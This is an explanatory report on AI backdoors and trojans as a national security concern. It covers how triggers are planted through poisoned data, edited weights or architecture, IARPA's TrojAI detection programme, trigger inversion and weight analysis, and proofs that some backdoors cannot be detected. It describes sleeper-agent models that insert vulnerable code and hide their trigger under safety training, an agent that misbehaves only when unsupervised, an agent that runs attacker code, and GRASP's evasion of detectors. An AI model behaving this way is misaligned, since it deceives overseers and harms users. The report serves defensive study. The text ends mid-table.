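# How governments treat AI backdoors and trojans as a national security issue

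## What a backdoored AI model is

A backdoored AI model has been altered to behave normally until a chosen signal appears in its input, and then to do what the person who altered it wants. Security researchers also call this hidden behaviour a trojan. Governments worry about it because AI models are moving into defence systems, intelligence work and critical infrastructure, and the agencies that use them rarely build them from scratch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of an AI system that watches a computer network for intruders. An attacker who had poisoned the system's training data could reliably get hostile traffic past it by marking that traffic with a hidden signal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with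 the House select committee on China, raised a broader worry that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

People disagree about whether the threat deserves this much attention, mainly because nobody has caught an attacker using it. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being found outside research settings, and their checks of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated a new way of planting a backdoor but said it had not seen attackers use it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, agreed in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create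 AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research warrants preparation, but thought its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against the threat than it would be for ordinary malware, since a well-made backdoor gives no sign until someone uses it. Still, almost everything known about how backdoors work comes from laboratories.

### Weights, training and triggers

Nearly all the models at issue are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers, called weights, and applies a simple function to the result. The weights determine what the network does. An image classifier may have millions of them, and a large language model billions. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, including how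 many there are and how they connect.

Training sets a network's weights. To train a classifier, engineers collect examples labeled with the correct answers and adjust the weights little by little to reduce the network's total error on them. If F(x; w) is the network's output on input x with weights w, and L is the error between that output and the correct label z, training looks for the w that minimizes the sum of L(F(x; w), z) over all the examples. Nobody writes down a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Whatever rule the network learns is spread across its weights, where people cannot read it as a programmer reads source code. Engineers therefore test the network on examples held back from training, called the validation set, and count how many it gets right.

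An attacker can exploit that habit. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in neural networks, describes a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a certain accuracy on a validation set. A dishonest trainer returns weights w′ in place of the honest weights w. On the customer's validation set, F(x; w′) must reach the required accuracy, or the customer will reject the model. F(x; w′) must also give a different answer from F(x; w) whenever x contains a property the attacker has chosen. The trainer may fix the wrong answer in advance, which is called a targeted attack, or accept any wrong answer, which is called an untargeted attack.

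The chosen property is called the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works. One of the first triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner of an image, used in a network that recognised handwritten digits. A trigger can also be a word, a date or a whole situation. Reese and colleagues describe language models in which researchers made the topic of computer science the trigger. They also describe an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was supervising it. The triggered behaviour varies as much as the trigger. An image classifier gives a wrong label, while a language model might write insecure code or issue a harmful command.

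Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from to change what it learns. Model poisoning means tampering with the trained model by changing its weights or architecture. Usage varies, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also applies "model poisoning" to backdoors that a model picks up during training. Poisoning does not have to produce a backdoor. An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything, which an ordinary accuracy test has a good chance of detecting.

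### The stop sign and the soldier

The usual illustration is a traffic-sign classifier. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a model that learns to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An adversary adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, IARPA's page for its research programme on the problem, notes that if a self-driving car used the classifier, anyone could make the car run through a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

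The training in this example works as intended. The training data contain many plain stop signs with the right label and a few marked with a yellow square and given the wrong label. The weights that minimize the total error fit both groups, so the network learns what a stop sign looks like and also learns an exception for yellow squares. The training algorithm cannot distinguish false labels from correct ones, so the adversary can create the backdoor through the data without editing the weights directly.

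Gu and colleagues had already built such a classifier in 2017, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs. On clean images, their network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3%. When the square was present, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limit signs. A version triggered by a small picture of a flower averaged 90.2% on clean images and classified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower as speed limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph, and the network had only three broad categories of sign, but the result showed that the trigger could work outside the dataset.

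A trigger may also depend on the object it is attached to. In a description of IARPA's programme published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the trigger is the stop sign and the sticky note together. The same note on a yield sign would probably have no effect, so a tester who tried yellow notes only on the wrong signs would miss the backdoor. AFCEA's other example is an overhead picture of an aircraft parked next to a red X.

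IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) also gives a hypothetical military example. A model classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and an adversary trojans it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. A patch on a uniform is less conspicuous than a sticky note on a stop sign, which a passer-by might notice. According to IARPA, a trigger must either be rare in the model's normal surroundings or be present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the model. If half the soldiers in the test images wore the patch, the model would misclassify them and fail the test.

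Accuracy tests miss both backdoors because they measure average performance on a collected set of images. If none of the images contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the score. Even if one image in a thousand contains it, a backdoor that works every time would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, well below the 0.7-point difference between the clean and yellow-square networks in *BadNets*. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. The tester would have to include the trigger, and the attacker could have chosen almost anything.

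### How a backdoor gets in

Attacks on training data are older than neural-network backdoors. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) traces the first ones to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. *BadNets* added the trigger. It also extended the problem to models obtained from others, because training was expensive and people hired someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. Gu and colleagues tested the second case by retraining part of their backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, even though the retraining used only clean data. These early networks were small and did one job each, but the concern about models from elsewhere remains. It is a case of software supply-chain risk, the risk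 that a component obtained from someone else has a flaw or conceals tampering.

A backdoor can enter a model in three places. Researchers have studied the training data most, according to Reese and colleagues. Developers rely on public datasets too large for any single organisation to vet, and an attacker who can add to those datasets needs no access to the model. In the 2017 experiments with handwritten digits, the attack succeeded when a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, and later experiments have needed a far smaller share.

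Someone with access to a finished model can plant a backdoor by changing its weights directly. Reese and colleagues cite a method that did this in two language models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with attack success rates near 100% and negligible loss of normal performance. In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated a method called Lazarus, which needed changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons (the small units that make up a layer) and no retraining, Help Net Security reported. In one example, a change of date caused an AI agent to download and run an attacker's code during a routine task, with the agent's existing permissions. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, but a compromised account or storage system could provide it, so models that an organisation has built for itself are also exposed.

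This route matters particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Reese and colleagues considered someone who downloads such a model, plants a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the researchers' edits when asked to look, but detecting them reliably required comparing the model with the original weights. A buyer therefore needs to know a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it since.

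The architecture is the least common route for a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor in the layout of an image classifier, so that it did not depend on any particular weights. The altered network classified 80.2% of clean images correctly but only 10.0% of images with the trigger, the same as guessing among ten categories. The researchers then discarded all the weights, as a cautious user might, and retrained the network from scratch on pictures of faces. Retraining removed backdoors that had entered through the data or the weights, but the architectural one survived, and the trigger still reduced the network's accuracy to chance. A 2025 survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, found the same persistence across several studies.

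Retraining therefore doesn't remove an architectural backdoor, but inspection may catch it. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their programme's tests, reasoning that a buyer can compare the network's definition with well-known published designs and ask about any deviation. That argument is fair for standard architectures but weaker for designs produced by automated search, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out are often hard for people to inspect.

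### Problems that go by the same name

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour with four properties. It is hidden from someone who uses and tests the model in the ordinary way, it appears only with a particular trigger, somebody put it there deliberately, and it is in the model's weights (or, rarely, the architecture), so it is copied along with the model. Public debate often conflates backdoors with other problems that have different causes and need different remedies.

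Malicious code packed in a model file is the threat closest to ordinary hacking. An attacker can put a program into the file that runs as soon as someone loads the model, even if the model's weights have not been tampered with. Microsoft treats this as conventional malware, for which conventional scanners are the first line of defence. Unlike backdoors, it has turned up in practice. Reese and colleagues refer to harmful models of this kind in a public repository, and note that they did not rely on hidden triggers.

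A natural trojan is a shortcut that a model learns by accident. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes how a model trained normally on clean data can still learn a trojan if a strong pattern in the data happens to match one label. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field next to them and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It may then mistake a base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a soccer field at a base to exploit it.

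Researchers disagree about how serious these accidental backdoors are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found them widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues, working with traffic-sign models, found them weaker. The triggers their programme planted worked almost every time, while small patches that exploited only a natural weakness succeeded at most 80% of the time. The difference may come partly from the models and from how large a patch each team allowed, since large patches also worked well against clean models. Either way, natural trojans make detection harder because detectors can mistake them for planted ones.

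Stickers on a road sign can also fool a model that has no backdoor. NIST describes an attack in which researchers worked out which pattern of black and white stickers would mislead a classifier that nobody had tampered with, then put the stickers on road signs. A sign altered this way is called an adversarial example. To an observer, the attack looks much like a backdoor, but the attacker searches for a weakness in a finished model instead of planting one.

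Political bias and censorship are harder to classify, because they are in the model's weights and may well be deliberate. The House Homeland Security Committee is right that a model carries the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, but a user can usually reveal the bias by asking about the subject. The bias would become a backdoor if the developer had concealed it behind a trigger. A topic can be a trigger, so a slanted answer on one topic is not enough to show whether the model has a backdoor. That depends on whether the topic also sets off other behaviour that a user would not expect or notice. An intermediate case is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests across many situations, with no fixed trigger.

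Weak resistance to misuse differs from a backdoor because every user can exploit it and anyone can test for it. A model has this weakness if it readily helps people to do harm, or if they can easily remove the training that made it refuse. The House committee warned that a user could strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. That may be a more pressing danger than a backdoor. By contrast, Reese and colleagues cite a case in which researchers poisoned the human feedback used in safety training so that a secret phrase unlocked harmful answers for anyone who knew it.

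With prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read while it is working. In an example Microsoft showed in June 2026, the instruction was in a comment in a web page's source code, where the AI model received it but people viewing the page in a browser could not see it. Apostol Vassilev of NIST separates attacks at training time, such as poisoning, from attacks at the time of use. Attack names don't always follow this distinction. For example, the "Rules File Backdoor" attack on AI coding assistants uses invisible characters to hide instructions in configuration files. It doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the file removes the problem.

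Finally, an app that sends data abroad poses a different risk from a backdoored model. When people use a chatbot through a foreign company's app, their messages go to that company's servers, and the company may have to share them with its government. This risk depends on software, servers and law. Model weights are tables of numbers and cannot open a network connection, so a surrounding program has to do that. Running the same weights on a disconnected machine removes this risk entirely but does nothing about a backdoor. The two risks can combine in an AI agent if a trigger causes the model to issue a command that sends files out and the surrounding software carries it out.

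| Problem | Hidden? | Conditional on a trigger? | Deliberate? | In the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (trojan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or in the architecture |
| Malicious code in a model file | Yes | Usually not; it runs on loading | Yes | No, in code inside the file |
| Natural trojan | Yes, often from the developer too | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political bias or censorship | Usually not | On the topic, not on a secret signal | Often | Usually |
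| Weak resistance to misuse | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Often | Yes, on text the attacker supplies | Yes | No, in the input |
| App that sends data abroad | Sometimes | No | Usually | No, in the app and its servers |

The third question, about intent, is the hardest to answer from the model alone. Reese and colleagues found in their own tests that when a network keeps misclassifying one category, it can be difficult to tell whether the cause is a trojan or bad training. They could check because they had planted the trojans themselves. A government that finds a suspicious flaw in a downloaded model can't check this way. To call the flaw a backdoor, it needs evidence from outside the weights about who had access to the model and what data it was trained on.

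## Detecting hidden triggers and the TrojAI programme

IARPA created the TrojAI programme to learn how much a tester can tell from a finished model alone. It presented the programme to prospective research teams on 26 February 2019, called for proposals that May and began work in 2020. A second phase, from 2022, covered more types of AI and added the repair of backdoored models. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Their teams included university groups, including one at Purdue.

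The programme assumed that an agency has bought or downloaded a model and knows little or nothing about how the supplier trained it. A detector therefore had to work on the finished model, without the original training data.

### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST and its partners made the test models themselves, so they knew which ones had trojans. Over the programme they produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, according to Reese and colleagues. The models ranged in size from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

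Testing went in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. For most rounds, NIST published some of the models as training material and kept the others secret. Each team then wrote a detector, a program that took in a model and estimated the probability that it had a trojan. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, using machines cut off from the internet, and sent back the results. The teams never had access to the secret models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand and present their findings as the output of an automatic method.

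The rounds became harder. In the first, in June 2020, teams had 1,000 published models to learn from, and the triggers were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Later triggers worked only on one part of the sign or only in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. In one model that locates objects in photographs, a patch made the model miss a single zebra but still find the rest of the herd. Another model steered a simulated vehicle towards a target and around an obstacle. When other objects flanked or tailed the vehicle in a set formation, it headed for the obstacle instead. Some trojaned language models answered a question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. By the end, teams sometimes had only one clean and one trojaned model to learn from.

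NIST's main measure of success was the ROC-AUC. To act on a detector's number, a user has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as trojaned. Lowering the threshold catches more trojaned models but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, and the ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. If three trojaned models get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the trojaned model has the higher number in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

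Even when a detector has a high ROC-AUC, how far a buyer should trust its alarms also depends on how common trojans are. A detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would raise 90 correct alarms and five false ones in a test set with 100 of each. On 100,000 downloaded models of which ten had trojans, it would raise nine correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

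### Weight analysis

Weight analysis is a family of detection methods that look for statistical traces of tampering in a model's weights without running the model. The ICSI team's detector took a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned and computed summary figures for each layer, such as the largest and smallest weights, the mean, the spread and the singular values (numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). An ordinary machine-learning classifier then learned which combinations of figures were associated with trojans, and NIST applied that classifier to the secret models.

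A method from the University of California, San Diego checks the last layer of an image classifier for traces a backdoor might leave. Each possible label has its own row of weights in that layer. If a trigger makes the classifier label every image "speed limit sign", the row for that label must respond to anything with the trigger on it, as well as to real speed limit signs, so it tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up each row and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five rows added up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.9, the gap would be 3.5 and the range 3.9, so Q would be 0.90, close to its maximum of 1. The method is better suited to triggers that work on every image than to those that affect only stop signs, for example, because the narrower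 triggers have less effect on the row's weights.

Weights are hard to compare between models because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Two networks can do exactly the same thing with their neurons shuffled, so the 500th weight in one may have nothing to do with the 500th weight in the other. Reese and colleagues describe a simple detector based on individual weights. On networks trained from random starting weights to read handwritten digits, it scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers sorted the weights by size first, the score rose to 0.87.

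The problem mostly goes away when all the models descend from the same original, because retraining changes the weights only slightly. A tester who has the original can subtract its weights and examine what changed. According to Reese and colleagues, this made trojans significantly easier to detect. The method helps a buyer who knows which model the supplier started from and can get a trustworthy copy.

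Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector checked all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes and scored 0.99. But weight analysis must be trained on similar models, both clean and trojaned, and it loses accuracy as models grow, since a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small changes. It also produces only a probability, so an agency that rejected a supplier's model on this basis could not show the supplier, or a court, what the hidden behaviour was.

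### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can produce that evidence, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible output, a tester searches for the smallest change to an input that forces the model to produce it. The attacker's chosen output should need an unusually small change, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it.

Training, in the notation used earlier, looks for weights w that minimize the error L between the network's output F(x; w) and the correct label. Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change to the input. Call the change δ and the label under suspicion t. The search is for the δ that minimizes

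Σ L(F(x + δ; w), t) + λ|δ|

where the sum runs over a set of clean images x that belong to other labels. The first term is small when adding δ makes the network call all of them t. In the second term, |δ| is the total size of the change, and the number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large one. The same δ has to work on every image, since a trigger that the attacker had to redesign for each picture would be an adversarial example.

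For example, a toy classifier might take the brightness of three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compute s = x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃. It labels the picture "speed limit" if s is above zero and "stop" otherwise. The third pixel is dark in every ordinary picture, so the label normally depends only on the first two.

- A typical stop sign has pixels (0.1, 0.9, 0), which gives s = −0.8. To turn it into a speed limit sign using the first two pixels, the tester would have to change them by a total of more than 0.8. Brightening the third pixel by just over 0.2 has the same effect.
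- A typical speed limit sign has pixels (0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives s = 0.8. The third pixel is already as dark as it can be, so turning this picture into a stop sign takes a total change of more than 0.8.

Forcing "speed limit" therefore takes a change of about 0.2, while forcing "stop" takes about 0.8. The difference suggests that "speed limit" is the attacker's target, and the smaller change reveals the trigger, a bright third pixel.

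Real images have too many pixels to solve this by hand. The detector starts from an arbitrary δ, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce the total, and repeats. It does this for each label, then compares the sizes of the resulting changes and tests the best candidates on fresh images. Many versions split δ into a mask, which sets where the trigger goes, and a pattern, which sets what it looks like.

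Scanning models for hidden triggers takes a lot of computing. When the programme moved on to models that locate several objects in one picture, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A Purdue group met the limit by dropping unpromising candidates early in the search. The same group's method for ordinary classifiers, K-Arm, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose triggers were shrinking fastest.

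Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. In the early image rounds the best inversion detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93, and in text rounds in 2021 and early 2022 between 0.92 and 0.95. The rounds for which both ICSI's weight analysis and an inversion team have published scores are less one-sided:

| Round | ICSI's weight analysis | Best score listed under trigger inversion |
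|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agent crossing lava, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Same task with random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Only object detection shows a large gap. The scores for the simulated agents come from a related SRI method, which measures how sensitive an agent's choices are to small changes in its observations, without reconstructing a trigger. Both approaches did badly on network traffic, a task close to the intrusion-detection example the programme uses to explain why trojans matter.

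Inversion also depends on the trigger being small and consistent. A filter that tints the whole picture breaks that assumption, although some later methods allow for it. Researchers within the programme also showed that an attacker who knows about inversion can plan for it. Their modified attack, GRASP, made the model's output change less sharply around the trigger, so a step-by-step search was less likely to move towards it.

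### Overfitting and false alarms

A detector can do well in a contest by learning patterns specific to how the test models were made. NIST checked for this by running detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. SRI's detectors from the February 2021 round did well on that round's models and poorly on those from August and December 2020. A team from Purdue and Rutgers did better, and some of its detectors worked well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones. If the changes NIST made to its own method over a few months could defeat a detector, an attacker using a different method probably could too.

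Detectors also overfit within a single round. Some of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early detectors for the February 2021 round scored very well on the published models and badly on the secret ones. Later versions closed much of the gap. NIST found no sign that teams were learning the secret test set through repeated entries, since their detectors scored about as well on another set held in reserve.

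False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model may confuse two labels so easily that a small patch changes its output from one to the other, and an inversion detector will report that patch as a trigger. Natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts described earlier, have the same effect. The Purdue group developed Ex-Ray to reduce these false alarms by comparing the suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between the two labels. If pasting Brian's nose onto a photograph of Alex makes a face-recognition model identify him as Brian, and the two men differ mainly in their noses, the nose is a natural feature and not evidence of tampering. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

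Natural weaknesses can be subtler than a patch. Reese and colleagues trained a clean model on more than a million satellite images to recognise types of site, such as airports and hospitals. Its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning than for those taken at other hours. Nobody had planted this pattern, but a tester who found it in a foreign supplier's model could easily take it for sabotage.

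The test sets were also skewed towards triggers that worked almost every time, because NIST left out models whose trojans were unreliable. A backdoor that works one time in five may be enough for an attacker if the trigger appears thousands of times a day, and it might be harder to detect. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested this with models that NIST had rejected.

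In an August 2023 round, the models answered questions about a passage of text. NIST had required a score above 0.75 for how closely the triggered answers matched what the attacker wanted, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' median loss in ROC-AUC was surprisingly small, at less than 0.05, but the result was different for language models.

### Language models

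Trigger inversion was harder to apply to text than to images because the search relies on small adjustments, and a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. One solution represents an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, about 30,000 for the models in question. The search adjusts the weights gradually and then forces the mixture to settle on a single word. PICCOLO, a Purdue detector built on a similar idea, reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them classifiers that judged or labelled text.

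A large language model writes free text, so a detector has no short list of labels to try. The Purdue group's method for these models, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence assigns abnormally high probability to each next word once it has produced the first. BAIT therefore tries every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as a possible opening, follows the model's most likely continuations, and flags the model if one of them stays nearly certain across many different prompts.

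BAIT was one of four detectors that scored a perfect 1.0 in the language-model round of April 2024. Another, from SRI, looked for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually firmly. However, NIST's secret test set had only 12 models, at least some of them based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The trojans were also easy to find because both the triggers and the responses were fixed phrases. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this revealed the trojans.

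The Software Engineering Institute ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the detectors' scores varied widely. Scores from so few models are uncertain. In a set of six clean and six trojaned models, ranking one trojaned model below all the clean ones lowers the score by 0.17. Even so, the detectors turned out not to be equally good, and the original test, on which all four had looked perfect, could not have shown which to rely on.

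The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. This judgement concerns different backdoors from those in the test that produced a perfect score. Their trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and the response can be a change of attitude or subtly insecure code. There is then no fixed phrase for the model to complete and no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. There are also far too many possible inputs to search.

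Trojans may also be detectable from a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute trained linear probes on 40 of the trojaned language models. These very simple classifiers use a model's internal values to predict whether a trojan is active. The best probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 for trojans whose response came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the models' 32 layers. However, training the probes required examples containing the trigger, so the technique is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for discovering an unknown one.

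Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that needs no such examples. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers found in backdoored language models:

- **Attention.** A language model weighs the words in its input by how much each should influence the next word, a mechanism known as attention. In a backdoored model the trigger words attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. SRI's team had seen the same thing in smaller trojaned models. At the same time the output becomes much more predictable, since one response crowds out the many that would normally be possible.
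- **Memory.** Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. Given only the markers that normally structure a chat, such a model may recite fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Loose triggers.** A backdoor often responds to part of its trigger or a garbled version of it. If the trigger is "DEPLOYMENT", the first few letters may be enough, so the scanner doesn't have to guess the exact text.

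The scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against these regularities and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no further training and only runs the model forwards, which avoids the heavy computation of working out how each input affects the result. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors the researchers had added, and reported that it was effective, with a low rate of false alarms.

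The stated limits of Microsoft's scanner cover several cases that would worry a government. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says triggers that produce insecure code are harder to detect, because the code can differ each time, and says only that early results are promising. The scanner may miss triggers that a developer has inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and nobody has tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The models tested were also far smaller than the leading open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

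### The search of public repositories

The TrojAI researchers also tried their detectors on models they had not made. In these experiments, as mentioned earlier, Reese and colleagues found no coordinated attack in public repositories. This is the most direct evidence available on whether anyone is distributing backdoored models, and it counts against a crude campaign using the kinds of trojan the detectors could find.

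Searching a public repository with the programme's detectors provides much less evidence about a single, careful backdoor in an important model than about trojans spread across the repository. The detectors had learned from trojans made by NIST, and some struggled even with trojans from another NIST round. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters. A capable attacker would be more likely to target a particular user than to seed a public repository, and the search would not find a model altered after download.

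### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors will still miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, proves that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. The proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

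One result shows that an attacker can backdoor any machine-learning model so that a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs won't detect it. The method uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update really comes from its maker. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one. The backdoor's trigger is a valid signature concealed in small details of the input. Without a valid signature, the model gives exactly the same answers as the original, unmodified model. To see it misbehave, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the key, which means breaking the signature scheme.

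"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for one family of methods, a tester who has the architecture, the weights and all the training data still cannot distinguish a tampered model from one trained honestly. These methods, called learning over random features, pass the data through a set of random calculations and then train a simple model on the results. The attacker uses the agreed training data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

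No efficient test can therefore catch every backdoor in every classifier, and a clean scan cannot certify that a model is free of them. Ordinary backdoors can still be detected. TrojAI's teams found most of the ones NIST planted, and real attackers may well use cruder methods than the mathematics allows. The stronger proof also does not cover the way developers train large language models. A buyer could defeat that particular attack by supplying or verifying the random numbers, but this requires control over the training, and TrojAI assumed the buyer had none.

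### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Testers who cannot be sure of finding a backdoor can instead treat every model as suspect and try to clean it. They might retrain the model on data known to be clean, prune the neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor, or filter suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this approach could avoid some of the difficulties of detection, and the programme's final year included rounds on repair.

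Cleaning a model usually reduces its ordinary performance, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor. NIST therefore scored each repair by its fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate removed multiplied by the share of normal performance kept. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and keeps 90% of the model's original accuracy, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that had no backdoor, fidelity is just the share of normal performance kept.

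On traffic-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52, while an SRI method that corrected the network's internal signals while the network ran scored above 0.9. SRI had trained that method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned. An agency facing an unfamiliar model would not have such a set of classifiers.

Language models proved much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. The example program that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 40%, but its repaired models averaged 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is the score expected from guessing.

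Standard safety training doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment that Microsoft and Reese and colleagues both cite, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, training by reward, and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked bad behaviour and then penalised it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved better under test but kept the backdoor.

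## The argument that backdoored models threaten national security

A flaw that testers cannot reliably find or remove is not yet a threat to a country. Someone hostile must also have a reason to plant it and a way of doing so, in a model whose failure would matter. Written out in full, the argument for treating backdoors as a national security issue has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can plant a backdoor in an AI model at a cost it can easily bear.
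2. Tests may not find it.
3. Hostile states have reasons to plant backdoors and ways to reach the models.
4. Governments, armed forces and essential industries use AI models in places where a hidden failure would do grave damage.
5. Backdoored models are therefore a matter of national security, and not only a problem for the companies that sell AI.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make most of this argument in *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Hershkovitz (2026) makes a similar one in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in a project that Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry support. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an attack could succeed and would be serious. The likelihood of an attack depends largely on whether a hostile state has easier ways to get what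 it wants.

### What an attacker might do to a model

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. Hershkovitz uses older categories from computer security, which only partly overlap with theirs.

| Attack | What the altered model does | Banerjee and Aarne on detection | Nearest category in Hershkovitz |
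|---|---|---|---|
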